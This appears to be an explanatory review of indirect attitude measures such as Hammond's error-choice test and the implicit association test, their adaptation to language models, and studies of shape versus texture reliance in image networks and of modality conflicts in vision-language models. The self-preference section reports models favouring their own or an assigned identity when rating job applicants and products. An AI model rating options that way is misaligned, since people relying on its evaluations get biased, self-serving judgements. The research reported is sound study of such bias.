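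*The impact of mental images on reasoning* uses another possible marker of visual thinking. In earlier experiments, people solved reasoning problems more slowly when the problems were easy to picture than when they were spatial or neutral, apparently because irrelevant images interfered. If images cause the delay, people who don't form them should not be slowed down. Two people could then solve every problem correctly but differ in how much the easily pictured ones slowed them down.

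The binocular rivalry method tests whether imagining something affects what people then see. *The Giant Black Elephant with white Tusks stood in a field* (2025) describes the method in a review of research on aphantasia. A person imagines something, then sees a different image with each eye and reports whether they saw one image, both or a blend. In earlier studies, the strength of people's imagery on this test predicted how vivid they said their mental images were.

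Suppose someone imagines one of two patterns before each trial and then reports seeing the imagined one 65 times out of 100, when chance would give 50. The extra 15 could come from imagery, or from a habit of naming whatever they were just thinking about. A tester can check for this habit by occasionally showing both eyes the same real blend of the two patterns. Someone who still reports the imagined pattern on most of these trials probably has a response bias, and their 65 is weak evidence of imagery.

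## Attitude tests that use errors, speed and word associations

An attitude is a disposition to judge something favourably or unfavourably. Since the late 1930s, psychologists have tried to infer attitudes from tasks that seem to be about something else, because people sometimes hide unpopular attitudes when asked about them. Several of these tasks use mistakes or response times, and researchers have recently adapted one of them for language models.

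### Hammond's error-choice method

In 1948 the psychologist Kenneth Hammond published an attitude test disguised as a factual quiz. On its key questions, both answer choices are wrong. For example, if a charity spends $20 of every $100 on administration, the choices might be $12 and $28. Someone who doesn't know the figure has to guess, and Hammond expected guesses to reflect attitudes, so an admirer of the charity would tend to choose $12 and a critic $28.

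One of Hammond's items asked for the average weekly wage of an American war worker in 1945 and offered $37 and $57 as answers, although the true figure was $47. Other items had a correct answer that hardly anyone could know. One asked how much of each dollar companies earned was profit and offered 3 cents and 16 cents.

*Resurrecting the Error Choice Technique* (Porter, 2010) describes a version with 20 such items and 20 ordinary factual questions. Hammond gave it to union employees and two groups of businessmen, telling them it was an information test and asking them to work fast and guess when unsure. The union employees' errors favoured labour more than the businessmen's did. The reliability was 0.78, so people who leaned one way on some items tended to lean the same way on others. Later researchers found similar differences between groups in attitudes to doctors, gifted children and people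 with epilepsy, among other subjects.

The number of errors on the key items is useless as evidence, because everyone gets all of them wrong. On an ordinary quiz the number would vary, but mostly with how much people know. The direction of the errors is better evidence, because ignorance alone gives no reason to lean either way. If one person chooses the pro-business answer on 10 of 20 items and another chooses it on 17, they know equally little, but only the second has a clear lean. Random guessing would produce a split at least as uneven as 17 to 3, in either direction, only about once in 390 attempts.

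A 1953 study by Kubany supports this reasoning. He gave medical and social-work students an error-choice test on national health insurance, and their attitude scores were practically uncorrelated (−0.03) with their factual knowledge. But the two groups' attitude scores differed significantly only after he dropped the items that separated the groups poorly, which makes the test look better than it would on new students.

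A tester also has to vary which answer is the larger number. Otherwise a habit of guessing high could look like an attitude.

### Attitude or one-sided information

Errors in a consistent direction can also come from what a person has read. A union employee may choose 16 cents because he read in a union newspaper that profits were high, even if he has no strong feelings about business.

In 1946 Newcomb reported how students at three American colleges answered a quiz about the Spanish Civil War. Students at two of the colleges had heard many lectures and seen films that favoured the Loyalists, while those at the third, a Catholic university, had encountered similar material favouring the Nationalists. Their answers correlated with their attitudes at between 0.34 and 0.57, ignoring the sign. But the lectures could have produced both the attitudes and the errors, so it is hard to tell whether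 the attitudes caused the errors.

Porter compared error-choice scores with answers to direct questions about attitudes to overweight people. He presented the error-choice items to students as a general-knowledge test on eating, weight and exercise. The two measures had a modest positive correlation in all three of his experiments.

He also tested whether the quiz resists socially desirable answering. In some sessions the students sat close together and wrote their names on the booklet, and the research assistant told them that she had struggled with her own weight. This pressure made the answers to the direct questions more favourable but didn't significantly change the error-choice scores. A test that measured nothing would also resist pressure, so this result is useful only because the error-choice scores correlated with the direct measure. That correlation was modest, so much of the score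 may reflect something other than attitude.

Two of Hammond's precautions, the ordinary factual questions and the time limit, turned out to do little to improve the test.

Porter's results partly answer a 1970 review in which Kidder and Campbell harshly criticized indirect attitude tests in general. By Porter's account, they reported reliabilities of only 0.24 to 0.56 for four indirect tests in one study, and found that indirect tests correlated weakly with direct measures and with each other. They also described experiments in which removing anonymity changed people's scores on indirect tests but not on direct ones, the opposite of what indirect tests were supposed to achieve. They also worried that employers could use hidden tests to reject applicants with the wrong views. Porter objects that they condemned error-choice tests, which had usually reached reliabilities of 0.78 to 0.89, along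 with much weaker methods, such as interpreting people's stories about ambiguous pictures.

### The implicit association test

By Porter's count, publications on indirect attitude tests fell sharply after that review and recovered only after 1998, when Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the implicit association test (IAT). The IAT measures how quickly people sort words or pictures with two keys. A test of attitudes to flowers and insects has seven blocks:

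| Block | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flowers | Insects |
| 2 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 and 4 | Flowers and pleasant words | Insects and unpleasant words |
| 5 | Insects | Flowers |
| 6 and 7 | Insects and pleasant words | Flowers and unpleasant words |

Someone who associates flowers with pleasant things should find blocks 3 and 4 easier than blocks 6 and 7, because flowers and pleasant words share a key in blocks 3 and 4. The correct answers are obvious and don't depend on the person's attitude to flowers. "Tulip" is a flower and "agony" is unpleasant, even for someone who dislikes tulips.

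The usual score, D, is in simplified form:

D = (average time in blocks 6 and 7 − average time in blocks 3 and 4) / standard deviation of all times in these blocks

If a person averages 850 milliseconds in blocks 6 and 7 and 700 in blocks 3 and 4, and the standard deviation is 300, D is 0.5. Someone who takes twice as long on everything also gets 0.5, because the difference and the standard deviation both double. Adding the same delay to every response changes neither the difference nor the standard deviation, so slow reading doesn't affect D the way it affects Riding's ratio of response times.

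A variant, the go/no-go association test, uses accuracy instead of speed. In one round, the person presses a key for any flower or pleasant word and does nothing for other items. Suppose she presses for 90% of the right items and 10% of the wrong ones, but for 80% and 20% when insects replace flowers. Her d′ falls from 2.56 to 1.68, and the tester treats the difference as evidence that she prefers flowers to insects.

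### The dispute over the implicit association test

*Implicit Social Cognition* (Greenwald and Lai, 2020) reports an average correlation of 0.50 between people's IAT scores on two occasions. At that correlation, about a third of people would score above the average on one occasion and below it on the other. The test's internal consistency within a single session is much higher, at about 0.80, so some of what it measures seems to be temporary.

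Estimates of how well the scores predict behaviour have fallen as researchers have pooled more studies. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, 2009) found an average correlation of 0.27 with behaviour, judgements and physiological responses. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) found about 0.15 for tests about race. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2019) analysed 217 research reports and found an average of about 0.10, with large differences between studies.

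If scores and behaviour both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.10 means that a person who scores above average on the test has a 53% chance of being above average in the behaviour. At a correlation of 0.27, the chance is 59%. Correcting the 0.10 correlation for a reliability of 0.50 raises it only to about 0.14.

Defenders of the test, including Greenwald, accept that these correlations are small but argue that a slight tendency can still do great harm when it affects millions of people, or the same person many times. They also point out that correlations tend to be higher when the test and the behaviour concern the same thing. Critics such as Oswald and colleagues reply that the test predicted discrimination no better than asking people about their attitudes, which removes much of the reason for using it. The defenders' argument can justify using the test to study large groups, but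 not to tell one person that she has a hidden prejudice.

The two sides also disagree about what the speed difference means. Greenwald describes the test as a window on thinking that works automatically. But Hahn and colleagues found that people could predict their own scores quite accurately, so the attitudes may not be hidden from the people who hold them. Several things besides an attitude can also slow a response:

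- Blocks 6 and 7 may require more switching between two rules, one for flowers and insects and another for pleasant and unpleasant words. In blocks 3 and 4, a person who likes flowers can simply sort good things from bad. People who find switching difficult would then get larger scores.
- Unpleasant words may stand out more than pleasant ones, and one of the two categories may stand out more than the other. Sorting is easier when everything that stands out goes to the same key.
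- People may be more cautious when an item's two meanings point to different keys, and wait for more evidence before responding.
- A person may know that her culture connects insects with dirt without disliking insects herself.

The last possibility raises the same problem as the union newspaper, since someone can learn a connection without endorsing it. Psychologists designed a personalised IAT to reduce this problem by using labels such as "I like" instead of "pleasant". Porter compared error-choice scores with the standard IAT in one experiment and the personalised version in another, and found no correlation with either. At least one of the methods must be measuring something other than a general attitude to overweight people, or measuring that attitude very badly.

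### A word test for language models

The time a language model takes to reply depends mainly on the length of the text and the computers running it, so it can't serve as the reaction time the IAT needs. *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's choices instead. The model receives two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words, and writes one of the names after each word. If it gives most words about home to Julia and most words about work to Ben, the researchers record a stereotyped association.

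*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, a presentation by Bai, Wang and colleagues, tested eight models, all trained to avoid expressing prejudice, on 21 stereotypes concerning race, gender, religion and health, and found widespread bias matching stereotypes in society. The same models can look unbiased when asked directly. GPT-4, for example, calls the claim that women are bad at managing people a stereotype without evidence.

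Bai and colleagues also asked models to make decisions about people, and these were often stereotyped too. In one example, GPT-4 chose Julia to lead a workshop on weddings and explained that she understood relationships. They argue that choosing between two people reveals more bias than judging each separately. A comparison can certainly exaggerate a slight preference. A model that finds Julia slightly more suitable for weddings may choose her every time, even if it would give her and Ben the same rating out of ten.

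The word test has a similar weakness. The model writes all its answers in one reply, so each answer can influence the next. Once it has given "failure" to one name and "pleasant" to the other, continuing the pattern is an obvious way to finish the list. Sixteen consistent answers may therefore be closer to one choice than to sixteen separate signs of an attitude. The test is also less incidental than the IAT, where people try to give the correct answer to each item quickly, because the model's whole task is to make the associations.

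### Self-preference

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, used the word test to examine whether models favour themselves. The model assigned words such as "love", "peace", "hate" and "war" either to its own name or to a competitor's. Each answer counted as self-preferring if it gave a good word to the model or a bad word to the competitor. If M is the share of such answers, the bias score is:

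Bias = 2(M − 0.5)

A score of 0 means no preference and 1 means every answer favoured the model. If a model leaves out one of 16 words and gives self-preferring answers for 12 of the other 15, M is 0.8 and the score is 0.6.

On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all favoured themselves, with average values of M from 0.87 to 0.98. But GPT-4o's preference disappeared when the researchers used its API, which lets programs send requests to the model. Apparently, only the website had a system prompt identifying the model as ChatGPT. When the researchers asked GPT-4o over the API which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

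This let the researchers assign an identity with one line in the system prompt. The table gives the share of answers that favoured the model's true name, with 240 replies in each condition:

| Model and competitor | No identity given | Told its true identity | Told it was the competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | 53% | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, against Claude | 51% | 91% | 0.4% |
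| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | – | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | – | 90% | 12% |

The preference mostly followed the assigned name. It also appeared when the assigned name was Kingo, a model the researchers had invented, so it can't depend on what the training text contained about a particular product. In models from four other families (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral), the preference also weakened or reversed under a false identity.

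Lehr and colleagues report enormous effect sizes, such as a Cohen's d of −37.5 for GPT-4o when it was told it was Gemini. Cohen's d divides the average effect by the variation between observations, and a model's replies to the same request hardly vary. Asking one model 240 times is more like testing one very consistent person repeatedly than testing 240 people, so these figures aren't comparable with effect sizes from human studies.

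The prompt "You are not ChatGPT" did not favour GPT as much as "You are ChatGPT" did, and it often strengthened the preference for the competitor. The two prompts should have favoured GPT equally if the name simply triggered positive associations.

Lehr and colleagues also considered whether the models were role-playing. When they added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, Gemini's preference didn't change and GPT-4o's fell only slightly. They take this as evidence that the models were not just playing a requested part. This argument is weaker, because models often fail to remove a bias when told to, as GPT-3.5-turbo did when Zheng and colleagues told it to consider shuffled options fairly. A model playing ChatGPT could also treat partiality as part of the character and stay partial despite the instruction. In the example that Lehr and colleagues print, GPT-4o describes its answers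 as based partly on "general perceived brand persona".

Their best evidence against role-playing comes from a version of the test that assigned the model no identity. Both GPT-4o and Gemini still strongly linked words such as "me" and "myself" with good words. But people also tend to write favourably about themselves, so a model could have learned this link from what they write.

GPT-4o's preferences between two chief executives suggest that fixed associations and assigned identity can both affect its answers. It favoured Sam Altman of OpenAI over Sundar Pichai of Google in 38% of its answers when told it was ChatGPT and in 9% when told it was Gemini. Lehr and colleagues think Pichai may have come out ahead both times because he is better known.

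### From associations to decisions

To test whether the preference affected decisions, Lehr and colleagues asked the two models to rate a job applicant, a security product and a medical chatbot. The applicant had praised one model and dismissed another, and each product ran on one of the models. These tasks are closer to incidental ones, but they have no right answers, so they measure partiality in ratings rather than changes in accuracy.

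When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it gave a score of 5.17 on a seven-point scale to the applicant who praised GPT and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini. When told that it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12 respectively. The differences were small, but the models significantly favoured whatever matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. Overall, the ratings implied that the models would choose the matching option 65.6% of the time. Telling them to be neutral lowered this only to 64.9% in the variants where the researchers tried it.

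The strength of the word association was a poor predictor of the size of the effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash favored itself over GPT in 99% of its word-test answers, but rated the security product almost the same whether it ran on Gemini (5.80) or GPT (5.79). When told its true identity, it even rated a chatbot running on Claude as safer than one running on Gemini.

An association may also not show up in a model's decisions at all. *Bias Transmission in Large Language Models*, by Morehouse, Pan and colleagues (2024), found that GPT-4 strongly associated surgeons with men and nurses with women. But GPT-4 evaluated information equally whether a man or a woman had written it, and it wrote equally strong job application letters for both. Lehr and colleagues cite this paper but describe a slightly different experiment, in which GPT-4o linked men with male-dominated jobs but did not systematically favour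 men when selecting people for them.

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It found that models' biases remained correlated with their original biases at 0.90 or above when the examples in the prompt were varied. None of the prompts tested for reducing bias worked consistently across models, tasks and groups of people. This is good evidence that prompting doesn't remove a bias from a task where the model already shows it. It is weaker evidence that a word association will affect a different task, and the case of GPT-4 and the job letters is a counterexample to that claim.

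### An attitude or a regularity of the text

A language model learns which words tend to occur together, so it almost certainly has some word associations. If most texts about nurses use "she", predicting text well requires learning that pattern. A model can learn it without being disposed to treat female nurses better than male ones, just as a historian can know which insults were common in 1900 without using them.

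*How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared the associations between gender and occupation in a model's training text with those in its output. The output was more stereotyped than the training text. Additional training to follow instructions reduced the bias somewhat, but the overall pattern remained.

This amplification could result simply from how the model chooses words, rather than from an attitude it has added to what it read. If 70% of the relevant sentences use "she", a model that always chooses the likeliest word will write "she" 100% of the time.

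A word association alone is therefore better evidence of a regularity in the text than of an attitude. Self-preference is stronger evidence of an attitude, because it changed with the assigned identity and affected ratings that didn't involve associations. But one line can reverse that preference, so it belongs more to the persona, the character the model is playing, than to the model itself. The model may still tend, across personas, to favour whatever it is told it is. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the strength of this tendency today is uncertain.

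A better test would control the training text and then look for effects outside the word list. Researchers could invent two charities, Arlen and Boreal, and train one copy of a model on stories in which Arlen's name often appears near pleasant words and Boreal's near unpleasant ones. The stories would contain no praise, blame or facts about either charity's work. The researchers would train a second copy on the same stories with the names swapped.

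Both copies would then take the word test and an error-choice quiz. In the quiz, they would read long accounts from each charity and quickly estimate figures such as administrative costs, choosing between two answers, one too high and the other too low by the same amount. If the copies had learned only which words go together, the training should affect the word test but leave their quiz errors evenly split between too high and too low. If the first copy also underestimated Arlen's costs and overestimated Boreal's, and the second copy did the reverse, the first copy's association would have become a disposition to judge Arlen favourably. That disposition would still come from text, but people also get some of their attitudes from what they read.

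The quiz would also need a positive control, such as a third copy with instructions to favour Arlen.

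## Experiments on how AI systems represent what they see

Two image-recognition networks can score the same even if one labels a photograph "cat" because of the animal's outline and the other because of its fur. Researchers have tried to find out which information a network uses, either by making pictures that combine one animal's outline with another's fur or by removing one kind of information at a time. For one widely used network, the two methods led to opposite conclusions.

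### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard image-recognition technology. These networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A CNN detects small patterns in an image and combines them into larger ones, so many researchers assumed it recognised objects by shape, as people mostly do.

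The test relied on cue conflict, in which two sources of information in one item point to different answers. The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects and 48 images of textures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. A program then redrew the objects in the textures of other things, producing 1,280 pictures. When shown a cat covered in elephant skin, ResNet-50, a common CNN, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and its next two guesses were a kind of lemur and a black swan.

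People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. Their instructions didn't mention shape or texture. The score for people and networks is:

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Here n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t is the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count. If a network gives the shape's category for 20 of 100 pictures, the texture's for 60 and something else for 20, its shape bias is 25%.

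People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50 had 22.1%, and the other three networks had between 17.2% and 42.9%.

The low scores came at least partly from the training images, not just the design of the networks. Geirhos and colleagues made a second version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer helped to identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. A network can classify many ordinary ImageNet photographs without learning whole shapes. A modified network that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones.

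### What the shape-bias score leaves out

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network's shape bias can't distinguish a network that uses both shape and texture well from one that hardly uses either. In their example, a network that recognises the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that recognises the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

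The shape-bias score can also rise while a network gets worse. Kim and colleagues stored the numbers inside several ResNets with less and less precision, which made the networks less accurate on ordinary photographs but raised their shape bias on the cue-conflict pictures. When they used new images to measure sensitivity to shape and to texture separately, both had fallen. The score probably rose because the networks lost sensitivity to texture faster than to shape.

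The score also depends on which answers are allowed. Networks trained on ImageNet sort images into 1,000 categories, but the cue-conflict test uses 16. If a network's first guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but "rabbit" isn't an option, the test counts its answer as "cat". With all categories allowed, the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested recognised the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. With only the test's categories, they recognised 20% and 30%. These averages would give a shape bias of 16% with all categories and 40% with only the test's.

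A more basic problem is that the editing may not preserve both cues equally well. For example, a keyboard drawn in elephant skin no longer looks like a keyboard. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the cue-conflict pictures, agreement was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures. People may therefore have answered with the shape partly because they couldn't identify the texture.

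Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise further objections. The texture fills the background as well as the object, which strengthens its influence on a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture. The textures also contain colours and fragments of outlines. The people in the original study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

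Geirhos and colleagues used such awkward pictures because their tests with silhouettes and line drawings, which contain no texture, were hard to interpret. The networks did much worse than people on those images, but networks often fail on kinds of image they haven't seen in training, so the result could reflect unfamiliarity instead of a reliance on texture.

### Removing one kind of information at a time

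Burgert and colleagues removed the conflict altogether. They took 800 photographs from 16 categories and made four edited versions of each. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up smaller parts, such as ears and wheels. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps most edges reduced the texture, and converting the image to greyscale removed the colour. They then divided accuracy on each version by accuracy on the originals:

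| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the researchers reduced texture, but only 28% when they broke up local shapes. They concluded that CNNs mainly rely on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. ResNet-50s trained on satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

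The same network can look texture-biased in the first test and shape-reliant in the second. Suppose it adds up evidence for each category. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape contributes 5 units to "cat" and the fur contributes 3, while the strongest wrong category gets 4 units from other details. "Cat" still wins by 5 to 4 if the fur is removed, but loses by 3 to 4 if the shape is removed. In a cue-conflict picture, editing reduces the shape's contribution to 2 units, and elephant skin across the whole background contributes 6 units to "elephant". The network then answers "elephant", even though it relies more on shape than on texture to recognise an ordinary cat.

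Over many pictures, such a network might have the shape bias of 25% calculated above. It might also recognise 90 of 100 ordinary photographs, 72 with the texture removed and 27 with the shape removed, so it keeps 80% of its accuracy without texture and 30% without shape. These numbers are close to the real results for ResNet-50.

### How much did each edit remove?

Removing information has a problem similar to the one with cue conflict, because one edit may do more damage than another. Burgert and colleagues checked their edits with standard image measurements. At almost the same setting as in the experiment, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the measured texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the measured shape. The two percentages are on different scales, but they are no reason to think the damage was equal.

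Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the damage on one scale. They described every image with the same set of simple visual features and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. A high J means that cats resemble other cats and differ from dogs. The damage done by an edit is:

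damage = 1 − J(edited images) / J(original images)

For example, if an edit lowers J from 2.0 to 1.2, the damage is 0.4. The researchers compared blurring, which reduces texture, with a distortion that bends shapes, at settings where both did about the same damage. All five CNNs kept less accuracy under blurring, which suggests they relied more on texture than on shape after all. At one representative setting, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blurring and 72% under distortion.

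Jiang and colleagues both changed the edits and matched the damage, so it isn't clear which change reversed the result. Their blur is harsher than the filter in the 2025 experiment. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the blur leaves about 35% of the texture, compared with 52% for the filter, and less of the shape. The matching also depends on the chosen features, since an edit could spare those features while destroying something else that a CNN uses.

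Kim and colleagues instead built images that contain only a clear shape or only a clear texture. They scored each network by the rank of the correct category among its guesses, with 1 point for first place, ½ for second and 1/100 for hundredth. On these images, texture made up 0.49 of the standard ResNet-50's combined score for shape and texture, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. But this score measures how well a network can use each cue when only that cue is clear. Kim and colleagues therefore infer a preference from two abilities, as Amit and Greene do with their score for thinking style.

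ResNet-50 follows texture when edited pictures force a choice between texture and shape. In ordinary photographs, how much it relies on each cue depends on how the tester removes that cue. The evidence therefore doesn't support calling it a texture network or a shape network without naming the test.

### When a picture and its caption disagree

Models that accept both images and text allow a more direct comparison between pictures and words. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested 47 of them on pictures in which a written word contradicted the object shown. The models named the word correctly 82.0% of the time and the object 72.1% of the time, and 35 of the 47 did clearly better on the words. The gap could come from a preference for text, or the models could be better at reading than recognising objects.

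Other tests found models that favour the image. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025), several models reported what the picture showed even when the question was about the caption. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could still recover the content of both the picture and the caption, and whether the two agreed, so the models had encoded both sources even when they answered from the wrong one.

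Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, measured how certain each model was when it had only one source. In one example, the image shows a red square, while the text says that the square has the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings, which are blue. The researchers made the images harder by adding other shapes or hiding part of the square, and made the text harder by adding steps of reasoning. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. With H_t for the text alone and H_v for the image alone, the relative uncertainty is:

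relative uncertainty = 2(H_t − H_v) / (H_t + H_v)

If the entropy is 0.3 for the text and 0.9 for the image, the result is −1, so the model is much more certain about the text. All six models became steadily less likely to follow the text as this number rose. Zhang and colleagues call the value at which a model follows either source half the time its balance point. A model with a balance point of −1 has an inferred preference for images, because it has to be much more certain about the text before it follows the text as often as the image.

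Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but largely because it found more of the images easy. When certainty is taken into account, Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger preference for images, as its more negative balance point shows.

### Predicting the choice from each source alone

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested how much of a model's choice its responses to each source alone can explain. They gave four small open-weight models 2,765 questions for which an image and a passage supported different answers, then blurred the images and replaced words in the passages to weaken the evidence. Their formula is:

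s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π

The result, s, is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the text's answer to that of the image's answer, so it is positive when the model gives the text's answer the higher probability. The starting preference, π, is the same log ratio when the model sees only the question. The evidence from the text, e_T, is how far the text alone moves the log ratio from π, and e_V is how far the image alone moves it. The weights β_T and β_V show how much each kind of evidence counts when the model has both, and they are the same for every question in a dataset.

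Suppose the text moves a model by +3, the image moves it by −2, and π is 0. With both weights at 1, s is +1 and the model gives the text's answer a probability of 73%. If β_T falls to 0.6, s is −0.2 and the probability falls to 45%, so the image's answer is now slightly more likely even though the text still provides stronger evidence.

Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases in which at most one source was damaged, then used them to predict choices on new questions in which both were damaged. The formula explained 69–86% of the variation in s, compared with 48–72% when both weights were fixed at 1. A rule that the model follows whichever source it is more certain about explained 45–61%. How a model responds to each source alone therefore explains much, but not all, of its choice.

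The weights are the part of the formula closest to a disposition. They predicted choices almost as well, without being refitted, when the researchers blacked out parts of the images and made the passages less relevant. Counting choices can mislead because choices also depend on how much evidence each source provides. Qwen3.5-4B gave text only 56–68% as much weight as images. But in a set of questions about real-world scenes, the undamaged text provided 2.88 times as much evidence as the image on average. After weighting, the text still counted 1.94 times as much, and the model tended to follow it. In a set about scanned documents, the weighted ratio was 0.95, and the model tended to follow the image.

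Accuracy is a cruder measure of evidence than these probabilities. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) reports that as researchers gradually blurred images, a model's accuracy on the images alone declined slowly, but when the text contradicted the image, its choices switched sharply from the image to the text. A slightly blurred image can be clear enough for a model to answer correctly from it alone, but not to outweigh a clear caption. Two models with 95% accuracy on images alone could therefore behave very differently when the caption contradicts the image.

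### The order of the two sources

Even a model's consistent lean towards text or images may come from where they appear in the prompt. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models two passages, one as ordinary text and the other as an image of text. The passages contradicted each other and the model's own knowledge. The researchers swapped which passage came in which form, so neither form had the more convincing content. Their score is the difference between how often a model followed the image and how often it followed the text, as a percentage of the two rates added together. It ranges from −100, when the model only followed the text, to 100, when it only followed the image.

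On one dataset, eight of the 13 models changed from favouring one form to favouring the other when the order changed. The method used earlier to separate a lean towards "picture" from a lean towards "yes" also works here. The average of the scores for the two orders estimates the preference for images, and half the difference estimates the preference for whatever comes last:

| Model | Image first | Text first | Preference for images | Preference for the last item | Preference for images, second dataset |
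|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 85 | 82 | 3 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 63 | 33 | 31 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −69 | 74 | 2 | 71 | 31 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −82 | −86 | −84 | −2 | −37 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly followed whichever passage came second, so a tester who always put the text first would wrongly class it as strongly visual. Claude and LLaVA kept their preferences in both orders, but those preferences were much weaker on the second dataset, where the two passages differed only in a name or a similar detail. Lee and colleagues conclude that the preferred form is essentially arbitrary. This fairly describes most of the other models, but it is too strong for LLaVA, which favoured text in every condition.

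Their score has the same weakness as the shape-bias score. A model that follows the image 4% of the time and the text 2% of the time scores 33, and so does a model with rates of 60% and 30%.

### Picture puzzles for language models

Some puzzles seem to require a mental image. For example, a solver might imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom, which makes a shape like an umbrella. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave language models 60 such puzzles, 48 of which were new and could not have been in the models' training data. They also gave 100 people 15 randomly chosen puzzles each. The people heard the instructions and weren't allowed to draw.

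Many puzzles had several reasonable answers, so other people rated how well each answer described a drawing of the intended result. Their ratings, combined with the researchers' own, gave each answer a score from 1 to 5. People averaged 2.85, GPT-5 averaged 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.65. OpenAI's o3 also scored above people, at 3.13, but this difference doesn't meet the paper's own threshold for significance after correcting for the number of comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about as well as people, and every open-weight model scored worse.

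McCarty and Morales consider three explanations. A model could solve the puzzles with purely verbal descriptions, descriptions informed by images it saw in training, or something like an internal picture. They favour an explanation based on language, mainly because GPT-5's score fell from 3.35 to 2.04 when they reduced its written reasoning to a minimum, and o3's score fell to 2.77 when it had to generate an image at each step.

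Neither result settles the question. More written reasoning gives a model more computation, which helps with most hard problems whatever the format. The reasoning could also contain something spatial, such as coordinates or a grid of characters. Image generators often put parts in the wrong place, so bad pictures would lower o3's score even if good ones would have raised it. The comparison with people is also slightly uneven, because the models could work in writing while the people had to put the figure together in their heads, though they could replay the instructions.

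The human results show that high scores don't require vivid images. People who reported more vivid imagery did no better, and the one participant with aphantasia had the fifth-highest score. The models' success is therefore good evidence that vivid imagery isn't needed, but it reveals little about what the models use instead. McCarty and Morales also suggest that a system could represent where things are, but not what they look like, in an internal map, which would be neither a sentence nor a picture.

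### What a second marker would look like

As with people, a claim about format needs a pattern in the results beyond the average score. Three kinds of evidence would help:

- **Errors.** Someone who pictures the umbrella but misreads it might answer "mushroom", which has a similar shape. Someone working from associations between words might answer "raincoat". A tester could prepare lists of both kinds of wrong answer in advance and count how often a model gives each.
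- **Difficulty.** Some puzzles take many words to describe but produce a simple figure, while others have short descriptions and complicated results. A system working with verbal descriptions should find the long ones harder, and a system working with pictures should have more trouble with the complicated figures. The angle of rotation could also help. Many texts mention that an M turned upside down looks like a W, but few describe an M turned by 50 degrees.
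- **Internal activity.** Researchers could check whether they can read the positions of the D and the J from a model's internal activity, then change one position and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Reading the positions alone would not be enough, because the vision-language models described above contained information that they didn't use in their answers.

Errors, patterns of difficulty and internal changes are each inconclusive on their own. A model might answer "mushroom" because texts often compare umbrellas with mushrooms, and a list of coordinates could produce the same pattern of difficulty as a picture. If all three kinds of evidence pointed to the same format, a purely verbal explanation would have to account for all of them.

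### Adding a second task to the prompt

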